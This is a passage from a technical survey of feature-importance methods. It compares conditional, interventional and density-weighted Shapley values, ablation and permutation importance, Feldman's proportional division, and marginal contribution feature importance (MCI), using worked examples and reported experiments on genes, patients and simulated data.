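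The same property might help an auditor detect redlining. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood but not race, race gets an interventional score of zero. It can still get a non-zero conditional score if the auditor includes it among the features being scored. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to find this hidden dependence, though they note that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies.

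The score is a rather crude measure for this purpose. In Example A, learning x2 alone moves the expected prediction by 0.8, but X2 scores only 0.4 because X1 conveys the same information. An auditor who wants to know how far predictions differ between groups would do better to look at v(2) or compare the groups' average predictions. Sharing credit can also make a biased model look less biased, as in Merrick and Taly's removal company example, where half the credit for a decision based purely on sex went to lifting ability. A positive score shows that the sensitive attribute helps to predict the model's output, but this can happen for acceptable reasons, so it does not establish unfair treatment.

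### Estimating the conditional averages

The conditional method needs an average prediction for every subset of features, which means 1,024 averages for ten features and 16,384 for fourteen. When the features are continuous, the data contains few exact matches to average over, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes experiment gave every feature the same score.

Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. One treats the features as jointly normal, so a standard formula gives this distribution. Another, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal formula only for the dependence between features. A third uses real rows and gives more weight to those whose known features are closest to the explained row's. The third worked best when only a few features were known, and the normal formula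 worked better when many were, so they combined the two. In a simulation with ten skewed features, the combination had an average error of 0.199 in the scores, compared with 1.182 for SHAP's usual approximation. The error is the distance from the exact conditional scores, so this result shows that the combination estimates those scores more accurately, but not that they are the right scores to estimate.

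They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the combined method found that one group of correlated features raised the predicted risk the most, while the usual approximation found that the same group lowered it the most. The choice of method can therefore reverse an explanation in practice, although there were no exact scores here to check against.

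Frye and colleagues developed two estimators. One uses a generative neural network to learn the distribution of the unknown features. The other skips that step and trains a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the output of the model being explained from rows in which some features are hidden. A single surrogate covers every subset of features. On a dataset of drug use, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the lowest achievable value of 0.0436, compared with 0.0536 for the generative network and 0.0634 for the interventional averages. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that a surrogate flexible enough to fit its training data as closely as possible reproduces the exact-match averages, with all their problems. The method therefore works only if something prevents such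 a close fit.

A separate model for each subset is usually more accurate, but training thousands of models takes a long time. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It can make predictions for a new table without further training. On an abalone dataset with eight features, it cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes and the error by 3.3 per cent compared with the previous best method. On census data with fourteen features, it took three days instead of 35 but was slightly less accurate. The time comparison somewhat favours TabPFN, because it ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors. TabPFN also did worse on models whose output changes in jumps. For a random forest that rated wines, its lowest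 error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for the best method.

Conditional scores are statistically uncertain even when they can be computed quickly. Gnasso derived confidence intervals for the global conditional scores and tested them on simulated samples of 500 rows. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true scores only 73 and 68 per cent of the time, and larger samples did not solve the problem. The choice between conditional and interventional scores matters most at such high correlations. Gnasso recommends giving highly correlated features a single joint score.

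### Weighting the model by the data density

Seeking a compromise, Yeh and colleagues state axioms for the value function that refer to both the model f and the data density p, which is high for common combinations of feature values and low for rare ones. Under their dummy axiom, a feature must add nothing if neither f nor p changes with it. A proxy that the model doesn't use, such as X2, may therefore get credit because p depends on x2. Linearity must hold for f and for p, and the symmetry axiom applies only when both are symmetric in the two features.

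They also require robustness, which means that changing the model's output on rare inputs should have little effect on the value of any subset. Specifically, if the change in output multiplied by the density is never more than ε, no subset's value may change by more than a fixed multiple of ε. The interventional method fails this test because it uses rare and impossible inputs. The conditional method can also fail when the known values are rare, because every matching row is then rare too, and a change to the model on those rows has its full effect on the average.

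Yeh and colleagues prove that only one value function satisfies all their axioms:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

Here x′ is a baseline row that supplies the missing values, as in Baseline Shapley. The only difference is that the model's output is multiplied by the density. A licensed ten-year-old has a density of zero, so a subset that produces one has a value of zero whatever the model returns.

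To test robustness, Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to depend on sex, then altered it to hide the dependence while keeping more than 99 per cent of its predictions on the test data. The score for sex fell sharply under the interventional method and by more than half under the conditional method, but only slightly under their own. The conditional result seems to conflict with what Frye and colleagues found. However, for one of the two conditional estimators, Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate rather than the model being explained. Exact conditional scores are the same for any two models that agree on every input that can occur, so the test is partly evidence about the estimators.

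The drawback of this robustness is that the scores no longer explain the prediction. They add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), the difference in the product of prediction and density, which few users are likely to have asked about. In Example A, with f = x1, the row (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the values are v(1) = 0.066, v(2) = 0 and v(1,2) = 0.152. X1 scores 0.109 and X2 scores 0.043, so the unused proxy gets 28 per cent of the total.

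Credit for a proxy may be acceptable, but the formula also gives non-zero scores to features that have nothing to do with the prediction. If the correlation in Example A is 0 instead of 0.8, X2 is unused and unrelated to X1, yet it scores −0.019 only because x2 = 1 is less common than the baseline value of 0. Both the interventional and the conditional method would give X2 zero. The formula gives non-zero scores even for a model that always returns 1, whenever the explained row and the baseline differ in density.

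The method at least takes less computation, because it needs only the density of each spliced input and no conditional averages. For a set of photographs, Yeh and colleagues estimated the density by training a classifier to distinguish real images from spliced ones. This took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate. They then removed pixels from each image, starting with the highest scores, and measured how quickly the model's output fell (lower figures mean a faster fall). Baseline Shapley, whose scores divide up this output, did best with 0.504, ahead of their method with 0.549 and the conditional method with 0.556. When they measured output times density, which their own method's scores divide up, that method did best with 0.207, followed by Baseline Shapley with 0.270 and the conditional method with 0.348.

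## Choosing features for a model: credit only for what the others lack

A clinic that wants to use as few blood tests as possible needs to know how much worse its predictions would be without each test. A redundant test should get little or no credit, even if it predicts the disease well by itself.

### What a feature adds when it comes last

The most direct way to measure what feature i adds to the others is ablation, also called leave-one-covariate-out. The analyst removes feature i, refits the model on the other features and records how much the prediction error rises. Conditional permutation importance avoids refitting by keeping the full model. The analyst replaces each value of feature i with a random draw from its distribution given the other features, and takes half of the rise in error.

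Let m(X) be the best prediction of Y from all the features and m₋ᵢ(X₋ᵢ) the best prediction from all of them except i. Let X* be a row in which the analyst has redrawn feature i. With squared error, the two scores are

ablation(i) = E[(Y − m₋ᵢ(X₋ᵢ))²] − E[(Y − m(X))²]

permutation(i) = ½ × { E[(Y − m(X*))²] − E[(Y − m(X))²] }

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that both are equal to

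E[Var(m(X) | X₋ᵢ)]

which is the expected variance of the prediction given all the other features. The reason is that the error of the best prediction, Y − m(X), is uncorrelated with anything computed from the features, so it cancels out of both differences. For ablation, this leaves the average squared distance between the prediction and its mean given the other features, which is the conditional variance. For permutation, it leaves the average squared difference between two independent draws of the prediction. That is twice the variance, which is why the definition includes the factor of ½.

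The two scores can differ under other measures of error. Ablation requires training a new model for each feature, while permutation requires estimating how each feature depends on the others.

Dividing the score by the variance of Y gives the share of that variance that a feature explains when it is added after all the others. In Example A, where X2 is a proxy for X1 and Y = X1, the best prediction is X1 itself. Its variance given X2 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so X1 scores 0.36. It has no variance left given X1, so X2 scores 0. In Example B, where X1 is the signal plus a disturbance and X2 is the disturbance, the best prediction is X1 − X2, which is the signal. Its variance given X2 is still the full 1, so X1 scores 1. Its variance given X1 is half that, so X2 scores 0.5.

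The noise-cancelling feature in Example B now gets credit for everything it adds, whereas the Shapley value gave it only half. However, the scores add up to 0.36 in Example A and 1.5 in Example B, although the features explain all of the variance in both. Each score is the drop in explained variance when one feature is removed and the rest are kept, so the scores need not add up to the total.

If X1 and X2 are identical, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both score 0. Du and colleagues point out that this happens whatever the features' coefficients are. A clinic that dropped every test with a score of 0 would therefore drop two identical tests and lose the information they share.

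Two features can both get no credit even if they aren't copies of each other. Suppose that Y depends only on X1, that X1 is the square of X2, and that X2 is equally likely to be positive or negative. X1 is redundant because X2 determines it, and X2 is redundant because only its square matters. Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal fixes the problem, because once one of two copies is removed, the other gets full credit.

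### The smallest sufficient set and the set of all relevant features

People who select features may want the most accurate predictions or a list of the features relevant to the outcome. Kohavi and John (1997) showed with several examples that these goals can lead to different choices. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) distinguish the "minimal-optimal" problem of finding the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification from the "all-relevant" problem of finding every feature that carries information about the outcome.

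Their analysis relies on two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it still adds information about the outcome when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it adds nothing in that case but does add information when only some subset of the others is known. In Example A, X1 is strongly relevant and X2 is weakly relevant. In Example B, both are strongly relevant. Two exact copies of a useful feature are both weakly relevant.

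Kohavi and John concluded that the best classifier needs all the strongly relevant features and some of the weakly relevant ones. Nilsson and colleagues correct both halves. A classifier only has to choose the more likely class, and a strongly relevant feature may never change that choice. For example, if a disease has probability x/2, where x is a feature between 0 and 1, "healthy" is always the better guess.

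The other, more useful correction is that the smallest sufficient set contains no weakly relevant features when the distribution is strictly positive, which mainly requires that every combination of feature values be possible. If changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can change the best classification, it must also change the probability of the outcome, so the feature is strongly relevant. An analyst with enough data can therefore find the smallest set by removing features one at a time, without testing every subset.

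Nilsson and colleagues expect most real data to meet this requirement, because measurement noise makes every combination of values possible. That seems reasonable for two instruments with independent errors. But data don't meet the requirement when one column is calculated from another, as with height in centimetres and inches. The best classifier may then need a weakly relevant feature, as Kohavi and John said.

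Noise also makes the smallest sufficient set larger. Suppose two tests measure the same quantity, which has variance 1, each with an independent error of variance 0.1. Either test alone explains 91 per cent of the quantity's variance, and both together explain 95 per cent. Each is strongly relevant, so the smallest set that predicts as well as possible includes both, but a clinic might not pay for a second test that adds only 4 percentage points.

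Redundant features can also make a fitted model worse. Nilsson and colleagues simulated five pairs of features, each with one strongly relevant and one weakly relevant feature. They trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, on 20 training sets of each size, from 10 to 100 cases. The classifier made fewer errors with the five strongly relevant features than with all ten. The other five added no information, but the classifier still had to estimate their weights.

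Finding all relevant features is much harder. Nilsson and colleagues prove that it is intractable even for strictly positive distributions, so they solve it only under further assumptions. They study it because biologists in gene expression research usually want to find every gene related to a disease, including those a classifier doesn't need.

### Choosing features by their Shapley values

Many analysts select features by computing Shapley values and keeping the highest few. Fryer and colleagues argue that the four Shapley axioms don't justify this, and that some of them conflict with the goal of selection. Symmetry, for example, gives two nearly identical features nearly equal scores, although the model needs only one of them. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full model, but selection is meant to find a smaller model.

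They also object to the averaging. In one of their examples, three passengers share a taxi, and passengers 1 and 2 live on the way to passenger 3's home. The fares are 3, 7 and 10, and a group pays the fare of whoever travels furthest. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which split the bill fairly. But a driver who wants the highest fare needs only passenger 3. The other two get credit for trips without passenger 3, which the driver would never choose.

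A statistical example shows the problem with this credit. Three independent features, X1, X2 and X3, each have a variance of 4. The outcome Y is their sum plus noise, and a fourth feature, Z, is the same sum plus separate noise. Both noise terms also have a variance of 4. Z adds nothing once the three original features are known, but with explained variance as the value function it has the highest Shapley value, 0.26, compared with 0.16 for each of the others. An analyst who keeps the top three features would therefore choose Z and two of the originals, which together explain 62.5 per cent of the variance in Y, whereas the three originals explain 75 per cent. Ablation would lead the analyst to choose the three originals, because it gives Z a score of 0 and each of the others 0.125.

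With a smaller budget, though, ablation gives the wrong answer. Z is the best single feature, explaining 56 per cent of the variance compared with 25 per cent for any of the others. It is also in the best pair, because Z and X1 explain 58 per cent, while X1 and X2 explain 50 per cent. But Z is not in the best set of three, so no fixed ranking can give the best set at every size. Peña and Nilsson prove more generally that, for discrete features, finding the best subset of a given size can require checking every subset of that size, because almost any ordering of the subsets by accuracy is possible.

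Fryer and colleagues also tried SAGE, a version of the Shapley value that measures how much each feature reduces a trained model's error. In the example with Z, SAGE ranked the features correctly, giving Z a score of 1 and each original feature 4. These scores are close to the 0 and 4 that the best model would get if missing features were filled in without regard to the known ones, so the improvement probably comes from the choice of value function rather than the axioms, which are the same in both cases. SAGE succeeded in two of their three tests, and they don't conclude that Shapley values are useless for selection.

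SAGE failed in a test based on what Fryer and colleagues call a "secret holder". In the simplest version, feature 1 is worth nothing alone but raises the value of any group it joins to 10. Features 2 and 3 are each worth 7 alone, and still only 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so an analyst who keeps the two highest-ranked features gets a value of 7, when feature 1 with either of the others would give 10. Feature 1 resembles the noise-cancelling feature in Example B, which also has no value until another feature is present.

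### The exclusion axiom

Statisticians were arguing about similar questions in linear regression well before machine learning took up the Shapley value. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, lists four criteria for dividing explained variance among features:

- Proper decomposition: the shares add up to the explained variance.
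- Non-negativity: no share is negative.
- Exclusion: a feature whose coefficient is zero gets nothing.
- Inclusion: a feature whose coefficient is not zero gets something.

In a linear regression without perfectly correlated features, a coefficient of zero means that the feature adds nothing once the others are known. Ablation then meets all four criteria except proper decomposition, and the Shapley value meets all but exclusion. In 2005, the economist Barry Feldman proposed a way to divide credit that meets all four.

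Feldman (2007), in *A Theory of Attribution*, later gave a general version for any value function that never falls when a feature is added. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which features can be added, but it weights some orders more than others. An order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the gaps v(all) − v(features so far), measured after each feature except the last. Orders that start with the most useful features leave small gaps, so they get large weights.

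With two features, each order has only one gap. In Example B, starting with X1 leaves a gap of 0.5 and starting with X2 leaves a gap of 1, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. X1 adds 0.5 in the first order and 1 in the second, which gives it 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.67. X2 adds 0.5 and 0, which gives it 0.33. In Example A, starting with X1 leaves no gap, so that order gets all the weight, and X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0.

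For two features, the calculation simplifies to

φ(i) = v(1,2) × ablation(i) / [ablation(1) + ablation(2)]

so the division just rescales the ablation scores until they add up to the total. This shortcut does not work for three or more features.

| Method | A: X1 | A: X2 | B: X1 | B: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ablation | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Proportional division | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

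Feldman shows that three technical conditions on the weights of the orders leave only two methods, the Shapley value and the proportional division. For example, adding a feature that doesn't interact with the others must not change the total weight given to any ordering of those others. Adding exclusion as a fourth axiom selects the proportional division, while adding an axiom that Feldman calls inclusion selects the Shapley value.

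Feldman's inclusion axiom is stronger than Grömping's criterion of the same name. It requires a positive score for any feature that adds something in at least one order. In Example A, X2 adds 0.64 when it comes first, so Feldman's axiom requires it to get credit, which contradicts exclusion. Grömping's criterion doesn't require credit for X2, because X2's coefficient is zero.

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) extended the proportional division to the explained variance of non-linear models in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Their field studies computer simulations with uncertain inputs, and engineers want to find which inputs they can safely fix at a constant value. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), which applies both methods to estimates of radiation dose from CT scans, warns that Shapley scores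 can make those inputs harder to find, because an input the simulation doesn't use may get credit. Researchers in the field call this problem "Shapley's joke".

Herin and colleagues prove that their proportional scores are zero for the largest set of inputs that the model can do without and positive for all the others. In one of their examples, Y = X1 + X2 and an unused input, X3, is correlated with X1. If that correlation is 0.8, the Shapley values for X1, X2 and X3 are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, while the proportional scores are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

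Herin and colleagues also simulated a robot arm with four segments, using 2,000 random combinations of correlated lengths and angles to see what determines how far the arm reaches. The length of the first segment got 35 per cent of the credit under the Shapley value and 48 per cent under the proportional division. The share for the second segment's length, which is correlated with the first, fell from 18 to 12 per cent. All eight inputs enter the formula, and none scored zero. Herin and colleagues value the clearer ranking that the proportional division gives, but they had no correct ranking to compare it with, so the experiment doesn't show that this ranking is more accurate.

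### Highly correlated features

The proof by Herin and colleagues assumes that no input is a function of the others, which rules out exact copies. Feldman likewise doesn't require exclusion when two or more features each add nothing after all the others are included. If both copies had to get zero, neither would get credit for the information they share.

This exception makes the scores jump. In Example A, the proportional division gives X1 everything and X2 nothing whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0.9999. If X2 becomes an exact copy of X1, the formula that Herin and colleagues use gives each feature half. Shapley values instead approach an equal split gradually as the correlation rises.

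The same problem affects features that the model does use. Suppose two features with equal variances have coefficients of 2 and 1. Under the proportional division, Grömping's formulas give them 80 and 20 per cent of the explained variance, whatever their correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the Shapley value splits the credit almost equally. The proportional scores reflect the coefficients, but when two features are this highly correlated, it is hard to tell from a limited sample which one has the larger coefficient.

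Grömping compared proportional and Shapley shares in simulated regressions with four features, repeating each set-up 500 times. The proportional shares varied much more between samples than the Shapley shares when the features were positively correlated, but they were more stable for features whose true coefficient was zero. Grömping prefers the Shapley value for its stability but recommends the proportional division when exclusion is essential.

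### Why these scores are a poor guide to the world

Exclusion is a sensible requirement for prediction, where a feature with a coefficient of zero is no help if the others are available. Grömping argues that it is much less convincing when the question is about causes. Suppose that exercise affects heart disease only by changing people's weight and blood pressure. In a regression that includes all three, exercise has a coefficient of zero, so exclusion gives it no credit, even though more exercise would reduce the disease. If instead weight affects exercise and exercise affects nothing, the regression could look the same, but zero would be the right score for the effect of exercise.

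The scores can mislead even someone who only wants to know which features are associated with the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may ask whether a biomarker is associated with the disease, whether the best prediction requires it, or whether some particular group of other biomarkers could replace it. Ablation and conditional permutation address only the second question. If the models are as good as possible, a positive score shows that the biomarker is associated with the disease given all the others.

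A low score can mislead. In Example A, X2 predicts 64 per cent of the variance by itself, yet both ablation and the proportional division give it a score of zero. Example B has the opposite problem, because X2 gets a substantial score although it has no association with the outcome.

Under squared error, a feature can score zero and still be associated with the outcome given the other features. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a feature affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average. The best prediction of the average doesn't use that feature, so ablation gives it a score of zero.

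Du and colleagues accept that ablation and conditional permutation are well suited to feature selection. But they object to reading a low score as a sign that a feature is irrelevant. If a biologist adds a second gene that is almost always active together with the first, the first gene's ablation score will fall almost to zero, even though its relationship with the disease has not changed.

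## Explaining the data: full credit for shared information

A researcher who wants to know what determines workers' pay might collect their age, education, experience, gender and last salary. Catav and colleagues use this example to show that explaining a model may not help someone understand the data. The last salary already contains most of the information in the other features, so a model may rely almost entirely on it. A correct explanation of that model would then give education a score near zero. Ablation would also give education a low score, because removing it would barely affect the predictions. But the researcher would still expect education to get credit if it contributes to pay.

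Other researchers had tried to adapt the Shapley value to such cases. Catav and colleagues think its axioms are the wrong starting point and propose three new ones.

### How extra measurements lower Shapley scores

They illustrate their main complaint with a biologist who suspects that a biochemical pathway is involved in a disease. The biologist measures many of the substances in the pathway, and their levels tend to rise and fall together. Since the Shapley value divides a fixed total among all the features, these substances mostly split the same credit, and each one looks less important as the biologist measures more of them.

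In a simple version of the problem, the outcome equals X1, and every other feature is a noisy measurement of X1 with a correlation of 0.5 to it. With explained variance as the value function, X1 has a Shapley value of 0.48 if there are ten features in all and 0.11 if there are a hundred, although it predicts the outcome perfectly in both cases. Each of the other features gets only 0.06 or 0.009, respectively, so X1 still has the highest score by far, and a biologist who looked only at the ranking would reach the right conclusion.

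Copies can also change the ranking. In another example from Catav and colleagues, three independent features are each true or false with equal probability. The outcome is true when the first feature is true and at least one of the other two is true. The value function is mutual information, which measures in bits how much a set of features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The first feature has a Shapley value of 0.65, and the other two have 0.15 each. If three copies of the first feature are added to the data, each of the four identical features gets 0.15 and each of the other two gets 0.18, so the most informative feature ranks last. If the identical features were proteins produced by a single mechanism, a scientist relying on this ranking might decide to study something else.

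A defender of the Shapley value could reply that the scientist should add up the scores of the four copies. Their total is 0.59, still by far the highest. But this only works if the scientist knows which features belong together, and even then it can fail when features matter only in combination. Suppose three features predict the outcome together but are useless unless all three are known. Each gets a third of the credit. If the data also contain two exact copies of one of them, the three identical features get a thirtieth each, which adds up to a tenth rather than a third, and the other two get 45 per cent each. To restore the original third, the scientist would have to treat the three identical features as a single player from the start.

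### Three axioms and the score they determine

Catav and colleagues assume a value function that never falls when a feature is added. Their axioms are:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least its ablation score, v(all) − v(all except i).
- Elimination: removing features from the study can never raise the score of those that remain.
- Minimalism: no score that meets the other two axioms is lower for any feature.

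The marginal contribution axiom requires a feature's importance to be at least the value lost when that feature is ablated. Ablation can understate importance, but any loss shows that the feature provides something the others lack. The argument for the elimination axiom is that some features are informative only in combination, so removing one can hide the importance of another. But measuring an additional feature should not reduce the credit given to one already shown to predict the outcome.

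Only one score meets all three axioms. It is called marginal contribution feature importance, or MCI, and it is the most that a feature adds to any subset:

MCI(i) = max over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Any score that meets the marginal contribution and elimination axioms must be at least as high as MCI. To prove this, let S be the subset to which feature i adds the most. If we remove every feature except i and those in S, the ablation score of i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which equals its MCI score. The marginal contribution axiom requires i's score in this smaller study to be at least that high, and the elimination axiom requires its score in the full study to be at least as high as in the smaller one.

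MCI meets both axioms. It is the maximum of a list of numbers that includes the ablation score, and removing features only shortens that list, so the maximum cannot rise. MCI is therefore the lowest score the two axioms permit, which is the one that minimalism requires.

Catav and colleagues introduce minimalism to remove an ambiguity, because doubling a score that meets the other two axioms gives another score that meets them. Minimalism also rules out scores that are not multiples of MCI, such as one that gives every feature the full value v(all), including features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Without minimalism, then, the axioms would not guarantee a zero for a useless feature. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, leave minimalism out of their axioms because they do not consider uniqueness a priority.

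Game theorists had used the same formula as an upper bound. Milnor introduced this bound in 1952, proposing that no player can reasonably receive more than the most they add to any coalition, and *Remarks on the reasonable set of outcomes* builds on it. Catav and colleagues instead use the formula to set the minimum that a feature may receive.

### What changes from the Shapley value

With two features, a feature's MCI score is the larger of what it adds alone and what it adds once the other is included. In Example A, the proxy X2 explains 0.64 of the variance alone and adds nothing once X1 is included, so it scores 0.64. In Example B, the noise-cancelling feature X2 explains nothing alone but adds 0.5 once X1 is included, so it scores 0.5. X1 scores 1 in both examples.

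| Method | A: X1 | A: X2 | B: X1 | B: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature association | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5 |

One-feature association is the value of a feature by itself, v(i). *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it marginal importance and warns that it can be large for a feature that is "merely correlated with the underlying signal". MCI is never lower than v(i), so it can also be large for such a feature. Catav and colleagues intend MCI to give this kind of credit.

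Two of Shapley's axioms survive. A null player still scores zero, and features that qualify for equal scores under symmetry have the same maximum.

MCI replaces efficiency with a weaker property, super-efficiency, which means that the scores of any group of features add up to at least the group's value. This is because, if an analyst adds the group's features one at a time, the amounts they add sum to the group's value, and no feature can add more than its MCI. The scores add up to 1.64 in Example A and 1.5 in Example B, although the total value is 1 in both.

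Additivity becomes an inequality as well. If a value function is the sum of two others, a feature's score is at most the sum of its scores under those two, because the two maxima may come from different subsets. Harel and colleagues show that, for the same reason, a global MCI score need not equal the average of local ones.

MCI differs most clearly from the Shapley value in its duplication invariance, which means that adding a copy of a feature changes no existing score. Suppose a feature adds the most to a subset that includes the new copy. The feature adds just as much if the original feature replaces the copy, and that subset was available before the copy was added, so its maximum was already that high. By symmetry, the copy gets the same score as the original. In the example with true and false features, the MCI scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 before and after someone copies the first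 feature. Janssen and colleagues trace the idea to Toloşi and Lengauer, who proposed a similar property for groups of correlated features in 2011.

Duplication invariance covers only exact copies. Adding a feature that is correlated with an existing one but not identical to it can raise the existing feature's score if the two are more informative together. The elimination axiom prevents the addition from lowering that score.

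### Tests on simulated data

Catav and colleagues first tested MCI on an outcome with three independent causes, Y = 3A + 2B + C. The features were slightly noisy copies of A, B and C. One dataset had a single copy of each, and another had twelve copies of A, four of B and one of C. They valued each subset of features by how much it reduced the squared error of a regularised linear model. They compared MCI with the Shapley value, SAGE and the model's coefficients. They considered a ranking correct if it put every copy of A above every copy of B, and every copy of B above the copy of C.

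All four methods agreed perfectly with this ranking when there was one copy of each cause. With the extra copies, the rank correlation was 0.68 for MCI and −0.68 for the other three. A correlation of 0.68 is about the highest possible here, because the correct ranking has many ties and the measure falls below 1 when scores differ even slightly between tied features. MCI therefore put the three groups in the right order, and the other methods completely reversed that order.

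Splitting credit among copies explains most of the reversal. A accounts for 9 units of the variance in Y, B for 4 and C for 1. If copies split the credit equally, each copy of A gets about 0.75, while each copy of B and the single copy of C get about 1.

The test is partly circular, because it counts a ranking as correct only if every copy of A gets credit for all of A, which is the point in dispute. Someone who wanted to divide up the variance could also get the right order by adding the Shapley values within each group. One-feature association did exactly as well as MCI, and it needs only one model per feature.

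The other simulation was harder for one-feature association. Catav and colleagues drew six features at random between −1 and 1, and the outcome was the sign of the product of the first three. Any one or two of those three are useless without the rest. The first feature contained a little noise, and a second dataset included two additional noisy versions of it. They trained a small neural network on 70 per cent of 100,000 cases, and it predicted the outcome with 97.2 per cent accuracy in the first dataset and 98.5 per cent in the second.

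One-feature association gave every feature zero. The other methods scored the three relevant features as equally important in the first dataset, but only MCI kept the first feature's score from falling when the noisy versions were added. MCI also identifies the subset to which each feature adds the most, which can help explain the score. For each version of the first feature, this subset was the second and third features, which matches how the outcome was constructed.

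Repeating the test with random forests gave similar results for MCI and the Shapley value, while the SAGE scores changed with the model. This is expected because MCI and the Shapley value used a newly trained model for every subset, whereas SAGE explains one model.

### Tests on genes and patients

The main test with real data used gene measurements from 571 breast cancer patients, each with one of four subtypes. Catav and colleagues selected ten genes that earlier research had linked to breast cancer and 40 others at random. They used logistic regression to predict the subtype and checked whether each method ranked the ten known genes near the top. Each ranking's score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher positions. A score of 1 for the top three means all three were known genes.

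They then tested whether the ranking of the ten known genes depended on which other genes were in the study. They drew 40 other genes five times, using only genes whose correlation with each known gene was at most 0.2. The last column gives the average distance between the resulting rankings, where 0 means identical rankings.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 | All 50 | Distance between rankings |
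|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| One-feature association | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.92 | not reported |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| SAGE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Ablation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

MCI did best, but it beat one-feature association only among the top 20 genes. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes have no strong interactions that logistic regression can detect. One-feature association would also have done well on the robustness test, because it scores each gene without considering the others. The list of known genes is an imperfect standard, since a randomly chosen gene might have an undiscovered link to the disease.

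In the 2020 version of their paper, Catav and colleagues tested robustness by adding three copies of whichever feature each method ranked first. On the gene data, the top gene fell down the Shapley value's ranking and the third gene rose to first, while MCI's top five stayed the same. They repeated the test on six public datasets. Under the Shapley value, the top feature lost first place in the heart disease and wine quality datasets but kept it in the other four, in two of them by a large margin.

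MCI's scores hardly changed on any of the six. Its top five wine features also stayed the same, but its ranking of all eleven changed more than the Shapley ranking did, with a distance of 0.18 compared with 0.05. Exact MCI scores cannot change when a feature is copied, so this change must come from estimation. The copying tests are therefore better evidence about estimation than about which axioms are right.

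The last experiment used data from 7,889 hospital patients with bloodstream infections. Medical experts had chosen 20 features for predicting which patients would die. Catav and colleagues scored the features with and without five measurements related to the red blood cell count, such as haemoglobin. Without these five, MCI, the Shapley value and SAGE all ranked the cell count fifth or sixth. With them, its MCI score rose by a factor of 1.32 and it moved up one place. Its Shapley and SAGE scores fell to about half, and it dropped one place in the Shapley ranking and two in the SAGE ranking.

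SAGE also gave haemoglobin a score of about zero and another of the related measurements a negative score. Catav and colleagues find this clinically troubling, though they note that these measurements can be computed from other features. A measurement adds little to a model that can reconstruct it, so the scores may be reasonable as a description of the model.

The data include no correct ranking to compare the results with. The rise in the MCI score might mean that the cell count is more informative when combined with the related measurements. It might also be partly an artefact, because the extra features create many more subsets from which to take a maximum.

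### When one-feature association is enough

MCI and one-feature association often agree because they are equal whenever the value function has diminishing returns. This means that a feature never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it, so the most it can add is what it adds alone, v(i). Example A has diminishing returns and Example B does not.

Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization*, extend this to cases where returns diminish only approximately. Their value function is mutual information, and they assume that, given the outcome, separate groups of inputs share at most a small amount of information, ε. They prove that MCI then lies between v(i) and v(i) + ε. They consider the assumption plausible for different kinds of input, such as sound and video, but restrictive for individual features. The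 assumption fails badly in Example B, where someone who knows the signal can work out X1 from X2.

Their experiments also show why MCI is a poor guide to choosing features. They divided images of handwritten digits into 49 patches and ranked the patches by MCI. The highest-ranked patches were all near the centre, where each patch is informative but many share the same information. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the patch that adds the most information to those already chosen, selected patches from all over the image and reached nearly the maximum information with seven. On data from traffic sensors, choosing features by MCI gave lower test accuracy than choosing them at random. Catav and colleagues advise against using such scores for feature selection.

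MCI is therefore most useful when features interact. An analyst who expects no interactions can use one-feature association instead, which takes a small fraction of the computation.

### The cost of checking every subset

An exact calculation needs a separate model for every subset of features. Janssen and colleagues timed this on gene data using random forests and got through only 19 features in an hour. Fifty genes have about a million billion subsets.

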